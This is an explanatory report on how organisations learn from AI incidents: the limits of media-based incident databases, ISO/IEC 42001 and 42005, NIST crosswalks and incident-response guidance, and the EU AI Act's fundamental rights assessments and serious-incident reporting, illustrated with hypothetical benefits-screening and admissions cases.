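*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines 9,705 articles from the AIID, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC collection. It describes all three as based on news media, so a harm may appear in all of them only because they picked up the same story. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. They think the AIID probably misses harms inside private organisations and in ordinary administration, which is where a benefits office would look for past incidents.

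Media attention also distorts trends. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even as its harms increase if coverage of another theme grows faster.

Technical detail is often missing too. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the AIID and AIAAIC lack basic fields for severity, cause and software version. The CSET and GMF taxonomies fill part of this gap for the incidents they cover. The version matters because a developer can change nearly everything about a product except its name, so an incident from 2022 may be weak evidence about the system that a city buys under the same name today.

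### Possible, but how often?

The most serious limit is that the AIID counts incidents but not how often systems are used. In a hypothetical example, two tools screen benefit claims for fraud, and the database has 20 incidents for tool A and 5 for tool B.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 5 |
| Claims screened | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Recorded incidents per million claims | 2 | 10 |
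| Share of incidents that reach the database | 1% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 50 |
| Actual incidents per million claims | 200 | 100 |

Tool A looks four times as dangerous as tool B by number of entries, but tool B looks five times as dangerous after dividing by the number of claims. If journalists notice a much smaller share of tool A's incidents than of tool B's, however, tool A is actually twice as dangerous. An assessor with only the database has the entry counts in the first row and cannot work out the other rows.

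Changes in incident counts over time are just as hard to interpret. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which could become safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road. If the distance they drove quadrupled and crashes doubled, the database would show twice as many crashes although the risk per mile had halved. In aviation, analysts can separate changes in safety from changes in use because they know how far people fly. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. For most AI systems, nobody publishes an equivalent of passenger miles, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without such a measure.

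An assessor who is listing harms doesn't need to know how often they occur. ISO/IEC 42005 asks for reasonably foreseeable harms, and one well-documented case is good evidence that a harm can happen. After Incident 101, a government could hardly call discrimination by a fraud-detection algorithm unforeseeable.

This reply seems right for the list itself, provided the assessor does not treat a lack of entries as a sign of safety. It does not apply to deciding which harms matter most. RiskRAG ranks risks higher when a real incident supports them, which is reasonable as a first guess but favours whatever journalists chose to cover. The city would still need its own tests and monitoring to estimate how often its system would wrongly hold a claim.

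## ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST guidance: handling incidents inside the organisation

Public incident data can suggest which harms the city should look for, but the city needs its own monitoring to discover that its fraud-screening system has started holding the wrong claims. Someone then has to act on what the monitoring finds. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI across an organisation, covers part of that work, and guidance on incident response, most of it from cybersecurity, covers more.

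### What a certificate covers

ISO uses "management system" to mean the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. If the city already has a security certificate, it can extend its existing procedures for audits and corrective action to AI. In March 2026, CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, and its national member bodies must also adopt the standard.

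In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, clauses 4 to 10 contain requirements for every certified organisation, including impact assessment (clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4), management review (9.3) and corrective action (10.2). Annex A lists 38 controls, which are specific measures that an organisation can leave out if it justifies this in a "statement of applicability". These include controls for event logs, reports from outsiders and communication of incidents.

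An organisation could therefore be certified without a plan for telling anyone about an incident, although an auditor would probably question a weak justification for omitting one. A customer who cares about this should ask for the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

### From assessment to corrective action

Clause 8.4 requires an impact assessment at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change. Clause 8.2 requires a risk assessment at those times and also when a significant change occurs, even if nobody proposed it. The difference may be accidental, but it matters to the city, which treated the supplier's update as routine maintenance. Under a literal reading, the city would need a new risk assessment once it noticed the change, but the impact assessment could wait until its next scheduled date.

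While the system is in use, control A.6.2.6 requires monitoring, repairs, updates and support, and A.6.2.8 requires event logs. The monitoring guidance includes checking the system's performance on live data, because performance can drift even if nobody changes the model.

Control A.3.3 also requires a process for people to report concerns about the organisation's role. The guidance, which is mainly for employees and contractors, recommends anonymity or confidentiality, protection from reprisals, and staff with the power to investigate. Control A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties, who would include a claimant whose payment is late, to report adverse impacts.

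Control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users. The city's users are its caseworkers, so a plan to tell only them would satisfy the wording. Under the guidance, organisations should also understand their duties to notify other interested parties and authorities, including the deadlines. The control is more useful at the supplier, whose users include every city with the same update. The guidance also recommends that the city tell the supplier about its concerns and require corrective action. A certified supplier that had kept A.8.4 among its controls would then have a plan for warning the other cities.

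Under clause 10.2, an organisation must correct a problem, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist or could occur, and review whether the correction worked. For the city, this would mean going back to version 1, paying the delayed claims and checking any other software from the same supplier.

However, clause 10.2 applies to a "nonconformity", which means a failure to fulfil a requirement, and the standard does not define "incident". The city had forecast that it would wrongly hold 4% of honest claims, so those delays broke none of its own requirements. The rise to 12% for non-native speakers is a nonconformity only if it broke a requirement. The definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", and an auditor could argue that equal treatment is one of them. Setting a maximum rate for each language group in advance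 would be simpler, and it fits the standard's guidance on acceptable error rates.

Top management then reviews the management system at planned intervals. It must consider trends in nonconformities, corrective actions, and monitoring and audit results, but incidents are not listed as a separate review item. If nobody classified the late payments as a nonconformity, the director would learn about them only from the monitoring results.

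The table shows which of these steps the standard connects.

| Link | Status in ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- |
| The impact assessment informs the risk assessment | Required (6.1.4) |
| The impact assessment informs how often to evaluate the system and what to tell users | Suggested in guidance (B.6.2.4, B.8.2) |
| Ineffective measures against a risk lead to a new treatment plan | Required (8.3) |
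| Trends in nonconformities reach top management | Required (9.3.2) |
| An incident counts as a nonconformity | The organisation decides |
| A report from outside leads to a review of the impact assessment | The organisation decides |
| Corrective action leads to a revised impact assessment | The organisation decides |

The last link is the most important for learning from incidents. Clause 10.2 requires changes to the management system after a nonconformity "if necessary", but the guidance on impact assessments only recommends updating them "as needed". An organisation could make the link by adding a question to its corrective-action form about whether the impact assessment covered the harm and whether it needs to change. A certificate does not show whether an organisation asks this, because an auditor could find every requirement met without it.

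### What event logs add

Control A.6.2.8 leaves most decisions about logs to the organisation. ISO and IEC are writing a separate standard on them, ISO/IEC 24970. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for a log entry into three categories:

- operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests;
- automated monitoring, such as detection of unwanted bias, attacks or model drift (a gradual change in performance);
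- human oversight, such as a person overriding the system.

The draft requires organisations to consider risk when they decide which events to detect and record. The city's impact assessment could help with this. It lists non-native speakers among the affected people, which would give the city a reason to record each claimant's first language. Without that information, the logs could not reveal the 12%. But a harm missing from the assessment may also be missing from the logs. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running.

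Logs can still reveal a harm that nobody foresaw. The city had not listed a backlog in its assessment, but if the log recorded when the system held each claim and when a caseworker released it, the city could calculate how long each claimant waited. To support this, the draft requires logging that makes it possible to trace several events to one another, where that is feasible and needed to manage a risk, and it recommends timestamps.

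VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes an entry that includes error codes, severity, the failed operation, attempts to recover, and the time. These fields suit a crash better than a wrongful hold, which produces no error code because the software is working as built. The city would also need to record the score and the result of the caseworker's check.

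According to VDE, only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should be kept long term. This protects claimants' privacy, but the city noticed its problem only at the end of a quarter. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the first two months of evidence. The impact assessment is a good place to set the retention period, since it should already cover privacy and how quickly the city expects to notice a failure.

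*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in early June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, which normally allows only editorial changes. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the European version as a final draft too.

### NIST's two crosswalks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes good practice as a set of outcomes, grouped into 19 categories under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* matches 11 of the 19 to clauses in a draft of the impact assessment standard. The eight without a match include all four Manage categories, which cover acting on risks.

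NIST has also mapped the Framework to a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, this time outcome by outcome. The table combines both mappings for the outcomes most relevant to incidents and monitoring. The middle column matches clauses to whole categories, so a clause listed there may not cover the particular outcome.

| Framework outcome | ISO/IEC 42005 (draft) | ISO/IEC 42001 (final draft) |
| --- | --- | --- |
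| Govern 4.3: identifying incidents and sharing information | 5.4, 5.6 | B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.8.4 and six others |
| Govern 6.2: contingency plans for failures in third-party systems | None | B.10.2, B.10.3 |
| Map 5.1: likelihood and magnitude of each impact | 6.8 | 6.1.2, B.5.2 |
| Measure 2.4: monitoring the system in production | 5.8, 6.8 | 9.1, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 |
| Measure 3.1: tracking existing and unanticipated risks | 5.9, 5.12 | 4.4, 8.2, 8.4 |
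| Measure 3.3: letting users and communities report problems and appeal | 5.9, 5.12 | B.8.2, B.8.3, B.8.4 |
| Manage 2.3: responding to a previously unknown risk | None | 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, 10.2 |
| Manage 2.4: switching off a system that behaves wrongly | None | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2, B.9.4 |
| Manage 4.1: monitoring plans that include incident response and recovery | None | 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 |
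| Manage 4.3: communicating, tracking and recovering from incidents | None | 9.3.2, B.6.2.6, B.8.5 |

An organisation that used only ISO/IEC 42005 would therefore have guidance on noticing a problem but little on what to do next. This gap matters less because an organisation can use the two standards together. The match for Govern 4.3 is weak, however, because clauses 5.4 and 5.6 cover the timing of an assessment and the allocation of responsibilities, not the identification of incidents.

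The second crosswalk is also imperfect. It lists B.8.4, on communicating incidents, under an outcome about documenting test sets but not under Manage 4.3, where it obviously belongs.

Map 5.1 includes public incident reports among the evidence for the likelihood and magnitude of an impact, but the two matching passages in ISO/IEC 42001 do not mention them. For the city, the AI Incident Database would be better evidence of magnitude than of likelihood.

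### What incident-response guidance adds

NIST's main guide to incident response is SP 800-61, which dates from 2004. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the first edition helped organisations build an incident-response function, whereas the third revision, from 2025, treats response as an integral part of cybersecurity strategy. The revision builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Lessons from an incident feed back into all six functions.

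Nelson, one of the guide's authors, presented it at a NIST workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. At the same event, Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, described guidance written specifically for AI by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US government agencies. Brennen lists nine topics for an organisation's policy:

- who takes part in the response;
- who makes decisions during an incident;
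- how to sort incidents by urgency;
- how to reproduce and verify an incident;
- when to keep watching a problem and when to step in;
- how to preserve the affected systems and data as evidence;
- how to communicate during and after the incident;
- who is accountable for the response;
- who revises the policy over time.

Assessment standards give little guidance on most of these. ISO/IEC 42005 covers who writes and approves an assessment, but the city also needs to know who can switch the system off outside working hours. Choosing between monitoring and intervening is particularly hard for a harm like the city's, because waiting another week for data would make the city surer that the update caused the harm but would also delay more payments.

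Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. Switching it off is not always the safest choice. The city receives about 385 claims a week and has enough caseworkers to check about 15, so without the system it would have to pay nearly all claims unchecked or delay far more of them. A hospital that switched off its dosing software would go back to calculating doses by hand, with the arithmetic errors the software was meant to prevent.

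The impact assessment can help here because its entry on benefits describes what people would lose if the system stopped. It would make sense to write the containment plan at the same time as the assessment. For example, the city could plan to return to the previous version and to pay any claim that had waited more than four weeks.

According to Brennen, few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. In-Q-Tel has an interest in promoting its guidebook, and the claim is not specifically about certified organisations. Still, the claim is a reason to ask to see an organisation's containment plan rather than assume from a certificate that it has one.

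### Where cybersecurity practice fits AI poorly

Cybersecurity teams have long experience responding to incidents, but they usually expect an attacker. In-Q-Tel and a partner examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and Brennen reports that 95% were unintentional. Companies may keep attacks out of the news, and the data predate today's AI agents, so the share could be different now. Even so, a plan that covered only attacks would have missed about 160 of these incidents.

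The city's incident would not qualify as an attack either. The definition of an AI cybersecurity incident that Raunak and Cihon use includes the words "without lawful authority", and the supplier had permission to install its update. Nelson lists several roles AI can play in an incident: it can be the target, deceive people, or make an attacker or defender more powerful. The list does not include a system that harms people when no one is attacking or defending anything.

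The difference affects each stage of the response. A security team might detect an intruder from one strange login, but each of the city's wrongful holds looks normal, so the problem appears only when someone compares the hold rates for the two language groups. In recovery, restoring version 1 repairs the system, but the city still has to pay the late claims and perhaps cover the fees of people who missed their rent.

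AI creates difficulties even when there is an attacker. In the abstracts collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that the usual stages still apply but that AI agents strain each one:

- the signs of an attack may be in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring does not look;
- containment means limiting what the agent has permission to do, since cutting off part of a network may not stop it;
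- recovery has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system, as well as repaired software;
- investigators cannot reproduce what happened unless someone saved the necessary information beforehand.

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services similarly sees AI incident response as the same planning cycle applied to new assets and failures. A team might have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, returning to an earlier model, and isolating a database that other systems need. It would also need help from machine-learning engineers who may never have worked on an incident response. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike emphasises the differences more, because traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure that is short-lived and often keeps no logs.

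Lambros and Saul seem right that organisations do not need to build new incident procedures from scratch. Roles, evidence and lessons matter whether or not there is an attacker, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation handle AI incidents within its existing procedures. But all three speakers were in a session on attacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence about malfunctions. If a benefits system malfunctioned, a city would want its benefits staff in the response team, since a security engineer is unlikely to know how a late payment affects a family.

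### Sharing, reporting and NIST's next steps

At the workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, added information sharing as a third category alongside reporting and response. The table follows the Forum's slides for NIST, with examples from the city.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
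| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | Usually from industry to an authority | Between internal teams and affected parties |
| Example | Cities with the same software compare their hold rates | The city tells an authority about the 12% | The city goes back to version 1 |

The Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This is a reasonable concern, because companies might stop sharing information if each exchange counted as a formal notification. But a company might also share a serious incident privately with its peers and treat that as a substitute for formal reporting. The Forum's own scheme covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and is not part of mandatory reporting.

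ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for telling users, interested parties and authorities about a system, but none specifically for exchanging information with other organisations that use the same system. The cities would have to arrange this exchange themselves or rely on the supplier.

NIST called the workshop partly because the US government had told it, in the AI Action Plan, to help bring AI into incident-response standards. NIST says it will use the results to update existing guidelines and write new recommendations. Its document that is furthest along is a profile that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft of December 2025 (NIST, 2026). In May 2026, a NIST manager expected the profile to appear "sometime this summer", with separate sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system (Washington Technology, *NIST aims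 for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026).

Those documents concern security. For incidents that don't involve an attack, Raunak and Cihon propose a separate workstream on misuse and malfunction, which would focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety". A benefits office's 150 late payments would probably fall outside that focus, so the office would need to write its own response plan from the general guidance.

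## The EU AI Act: rights assessments by deployers, incident reports by providers

Most of the standards described so far are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes both impact assessments and incident reports compulsory for some AI systems. The deployer, which uses the system, must assess beforehand how it could affect people's rights, and the provider, which developed the system and put it on the market, must report serious harm afterwards. For example, if a public university buys software that ranks applicants, the university writes the assessment and the software company writes any incident reports.

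Both duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, credit and critical infrastructure. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product.

### Who must assess fundamental rights

Under the Act's text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. They are:

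- bodies governed by public law;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- anyone who uses AI to score people's credit, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The university needs a FRIA for its admissions software, and the city that screens benefit claims probably does too. A private company that sorts job applications with AI does not need one, although Annex III lists employment as a high-risk use. A public hospital with software that recommends drug doses does not need one either, because that software is high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III.

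### The six required contents

A FRIA has to contain:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information from the provider;
5. how the deployer will put human oversight into practice;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

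The first five resemble parts of an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment. The sixth relates directly to incidents, because before the university ranks any applicants, it has to decide what it will do if the ranking goes wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a copy of the provision, contains no further detail on this item, so a deployer could probably satisfy the wording by briefly mentioning an ethics committee and giving an email address for complaints.

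To make the entry useful, the university could name the person who can stop the ranking during the admissions season if the software marks down applicants from migrant families, and say how staff would score applications without it. It could also say how it would find and reconsider applicants it had already rejected, and who would tell the software company. With these details, the sixth item would be close to the containment plan that Brennen recommends for every AI system.

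The university can reuse an earlier FRIA in a similar case, or rely on an assessment by the provider. It must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If it later considers any of the six items to have changed or to be out of date, it must update the information. An incident could easily show that the list of risks was out of date, but the university decides whether it did, much as under ISO/IEC 42005.

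### The draft template

Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the form they will use, which the Commission published in draft on 16 November 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The form follows the structure of Article 27 and turns its contents into questions, which critics found missing from the ISO standard.

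A draft explanatory notice covers who needs to do a FRIA, when to do it, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the AI Office will offer an automated version online.

Many deployers will already have done a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets them refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This saves work, but a university that relies on its privacy assessment may describe in detail who can read the applications but barely address who gets rejected.

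### Rating the risk to each right

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Article 27 provides no method for rating either. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the elements of a model template. In Mantelero's approach, the assessor considers each right separately. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the number of people it could affect. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome or reverse it.

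The table applies these four factors to the university, using invented grades on a scale of low, medium, high and very high. For simplicity, each pair of grades is averaged and rounded up.

| Right and risk | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-discrimination: lower scores for applicants from migrant families | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
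| Education: the software misreads a good applicant's grades | High | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Data protection: a leak of applicants' records | Low | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Assessing each right separately prevents the university from using good data security to offset discrimination. Grading the effort needed to reverse a harm is also useful, because that effort depends partly on the deployer. A wrong rejection is easy to correct in May but very hard to correct in October, when the course is full, so the university could lower that grade by checking scores earlier.

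A low grade does not make an infringement lawful. If the software discriminates illegally against three applicants, the university has broken the law, however small the exposure. The grades can help the university decide what to fix first.

### Criticism of the FRIA

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments and effective transparency. The university could complete all six items without speaking to an applicant, since the Act only suggests in its preamble that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. The Act does slightly better on transparency, because it requires public authorities, though not private lenders and insurers, to put a summary of their findings in an EU database.

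FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, wants the EU and its member states to give the authorities that will oversee these rules enough money, staff and technical support. Without staff, an authority might not read the FRIAs it receives. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in summer 2026 that only a few had told the Commission whom to contact.

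By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July amendment was mostly cosmetic and only bought time. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, responds to such arguments by saying that assessing risks to rights is good for business as well as good practice, and that simplification should not come at the expense of rights.

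The FRIA is hard to call excessive, since it has six items and deployers can reuse earlier work for most of them. The criticism of its scope seems stronger, particularly for private employers. The Commission gives a biased hiring tool as one of its main examples of an incident that a provider must report, but most companies that use such tools do not have to assess the risk.

### What counts as a serious incident

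Article 73 requires providers to report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that involves an AI system and directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them. The European Commission tries to make them more precise in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

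| Outcome in Article 3(49) | Reading in the draft guidance |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Death, or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening injury, a hospital stay, impairment of a body function, and serious psychological disease |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure or nobody can restore essential records |
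| (c) Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights in the EU Charter, on a large scale |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property must be unfit for its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price; environmental harm includes contamination |

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions from (b). If an AI system blacked out a country for three days and engineers then restored everything, the blackout would probably not qualify. The provider would have to report it only if it had led to another of the outcomes, such as a death.

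The reading of (c) is the most contentious. Unlike the other outcomes, it does not contain the word "serious", so read literally, a single infringement would count. The draft adds the conditions of significance and scale because the duty is meant for serious incidents, and because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

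Some filter is sensible, but this one is hard for a deployer to apply. The university might see twelve suspicious rejections and conclude that the scale is small. If 50 universities use the same software, there may be 600 such rejections in total. Only the provider is well placed to add them up, and it can do so only if the universities tell it about their cases.

The two conditions also resemble two of Mantelero's factors, gravity and exposure. A deployer that has graded these in its FRIA already has a rough idea of which failures would be reportable.

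The Act does not define "incident". The draft describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. The stated performance therefore serves as a baseline, and it has the same weakness as the city's forecast for its benefits system, because a high error rate stated in the documentation is not a deviation. The resulting harm could still infringe people's rights, and the draft's own examples suggest that the Commission would want it reported.

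### The causal test

The system must have caused the harm, or be reasonably likely to have caused it. According to the European Commission, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have.

Providers must report an incident even if their AI system caused the harm indirectly and a person made the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and the physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

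In another example, a credit system wrongly flags one person as unreliable, and a lender then refuses them a loan. The system indirectly causes the refusal, which passes the causal test, but the case would probably fail the test of seriousness because one refused loan would hardly be an infringement "on a large scale".

The draft limits causation to cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. If the software company's risk assessment had listed "admissions staff reject everyone below the cut-off without reading the file" as a foreseeable misuse, the company could hardly call that behaviour unexpected later. A company that had left it off the list could more easily do so. The legal test is what was reasonably foreseeable, whatever the company wrote down, but an authority would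 have to argue after the event that the misuse was foreseeable.

### Fifteen, ten and two days

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within deadlines that run from the day it becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Latest time for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
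| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across at least three member states. Under the draft guidance, it must also be a serious incident. Biased admissions software used in four member states might qualify, and its provider would then have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

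Two days is little time to determine whether a power station can be repaired, let alone what part the software played. The Act therefore allows an incomplete first report, and the draft recommends submitting one when it is unclear whether a disruption is irreversible. This partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. According to the European Commission, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs. A provider that plans to respond to any failure by immediately restoring the previous version should therefore first save a copy of the faulty version and inform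 the authorities.

The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. It must tell the Commission about every serious incident, and it must also tell the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights.

### When Article 73 applies

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that the Commission had not published a final version, and none seems to have appeared since. The thresholds above could therefore change.

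Providers' duty to report incidents under Article 73 keeps the AI Act's general starting date. The July amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The date is hard to establish from summaries, many of which say that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

| Provision | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
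| Article 3(49), the definition of a serious incident | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 72 and 73, monitoring and incident reports by providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 6, 9, 26 and 27 for Annex III systems: classification, risk management, deployers' duties and the FRIA | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 6, 9 and 26 for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply yet. The most natural reading is that the duty is in force but does not yet cover any system. Providers of Annex III systems would have to start reporting on 2 December 2027, and providers of Annex I systems on 2 August 2028.

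Other parts of the amendment support this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires of providers, which would be odd if they already had to have one. For machinery, the preamble links the date of new rules modelled on Articles 72 and 73 to the start of the high-risk rules, to avoid a legal gap. Still, the text does not state that Article 73 has to wait. Annex III already lists admissions software, so a cautious provider that learned of a serious incident now would get legal advice before deciding not to report it.

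If a provider puts a system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A provider that put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without having to report serious incidents, as long as the design did not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

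### How information passes between deployer and provider

Dividing the records makes sense in principle. The university knows its applicants, and the software company knows the model and can compare customers. But each needs information from the other, and the Act arranges the exchange in several steps:

1. Before use, the provider supplies instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks. The deployer must take this information into account in its FRIA.
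2. During use, the deployer monitors the system according to those instructions and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months. Where relevant, it informs the provider (Article 26).
3. The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life, from deployers and other sources (Article 72).
4. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (Article 26 again).
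5. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred (Article 73).

The deployer is therefore often the first to report, although its message can be much shorter than the provider's. It also has to recognise a serious incident without the provider's data. The FRIA should help with this, since an admissions officer who has read its entry on migrant families is more likely to notice a pattern in the rejections.

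The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the draft treats it as unreachable, and the deployer takes over its duty to report. Together, these periods can use up the whole two-day limit. Suppose the university discovers at noon on Monday that software in use across Europe has discriminated on a large scale. It informs the company at noon on Tuesday and waits until noon on Wednesday for an answer. It has followed the guidance but has no time left to report, if the two days run from its own discovery. A deployer facing the two-day limit should start writing its own report while it waits.

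Information flows back to deployers less reliably. A provider that finds its system does not comply with the Act must correct it and inform the deployers. But a system can comply and still take part in a serious incident, for example because staff misuse it in a foreseeable way. In that case, the Act does not clearly oblige the company to warn the 49 other universities using the system, whose FRIAs may all have missed the same risk.

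The market surveillance authority is well placed to compare the two records because it normally receives both. It could check whether the university had foreseen the harm and had done what it promised in the sixth item of its FRIA, though neither Article 27 nor Article 73 requires this comparison. National equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights might well make the comparison themselves. They can ask the authority for the documents, and under the July amendment the authority must provide what they need without undue delay.

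The same amendment can also send the two records to different places. When one company, or one corporate group, develops both a general-purpose AI model and a system based on it, the AI Office usually supervises the provider, and incident reports go there. The AI Office forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. Other companies' and public bodies' FRIAs still go to their national authorities. If a Spanish university used such a system from a provider represented in Ireland, the Spanish authority would hold the FRIA and the Irish one would receive the details of the incident. The Spanish authority would at least have the university's own message about it. (Providers of general-purpose models also have a separate duty to report serious incidents.)

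### Near misses

Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses, because a serious incident must lead to harm. If an employee notices that the software has put every applicant from one region at the bottom of the list, and corrects the list before anyone gets a rejection, the provider does not have to report it. The event would qualify as a hazard on the OECD's form.

The employee's discovery could well trigger another duty. A deployer that has reason to think a system could present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions, must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. This duty is stricter than incident reporting in one respect, because the university would have to stop using the software. That also gives a busy admissions office a reason to treat the discovery as a harmless glitch.

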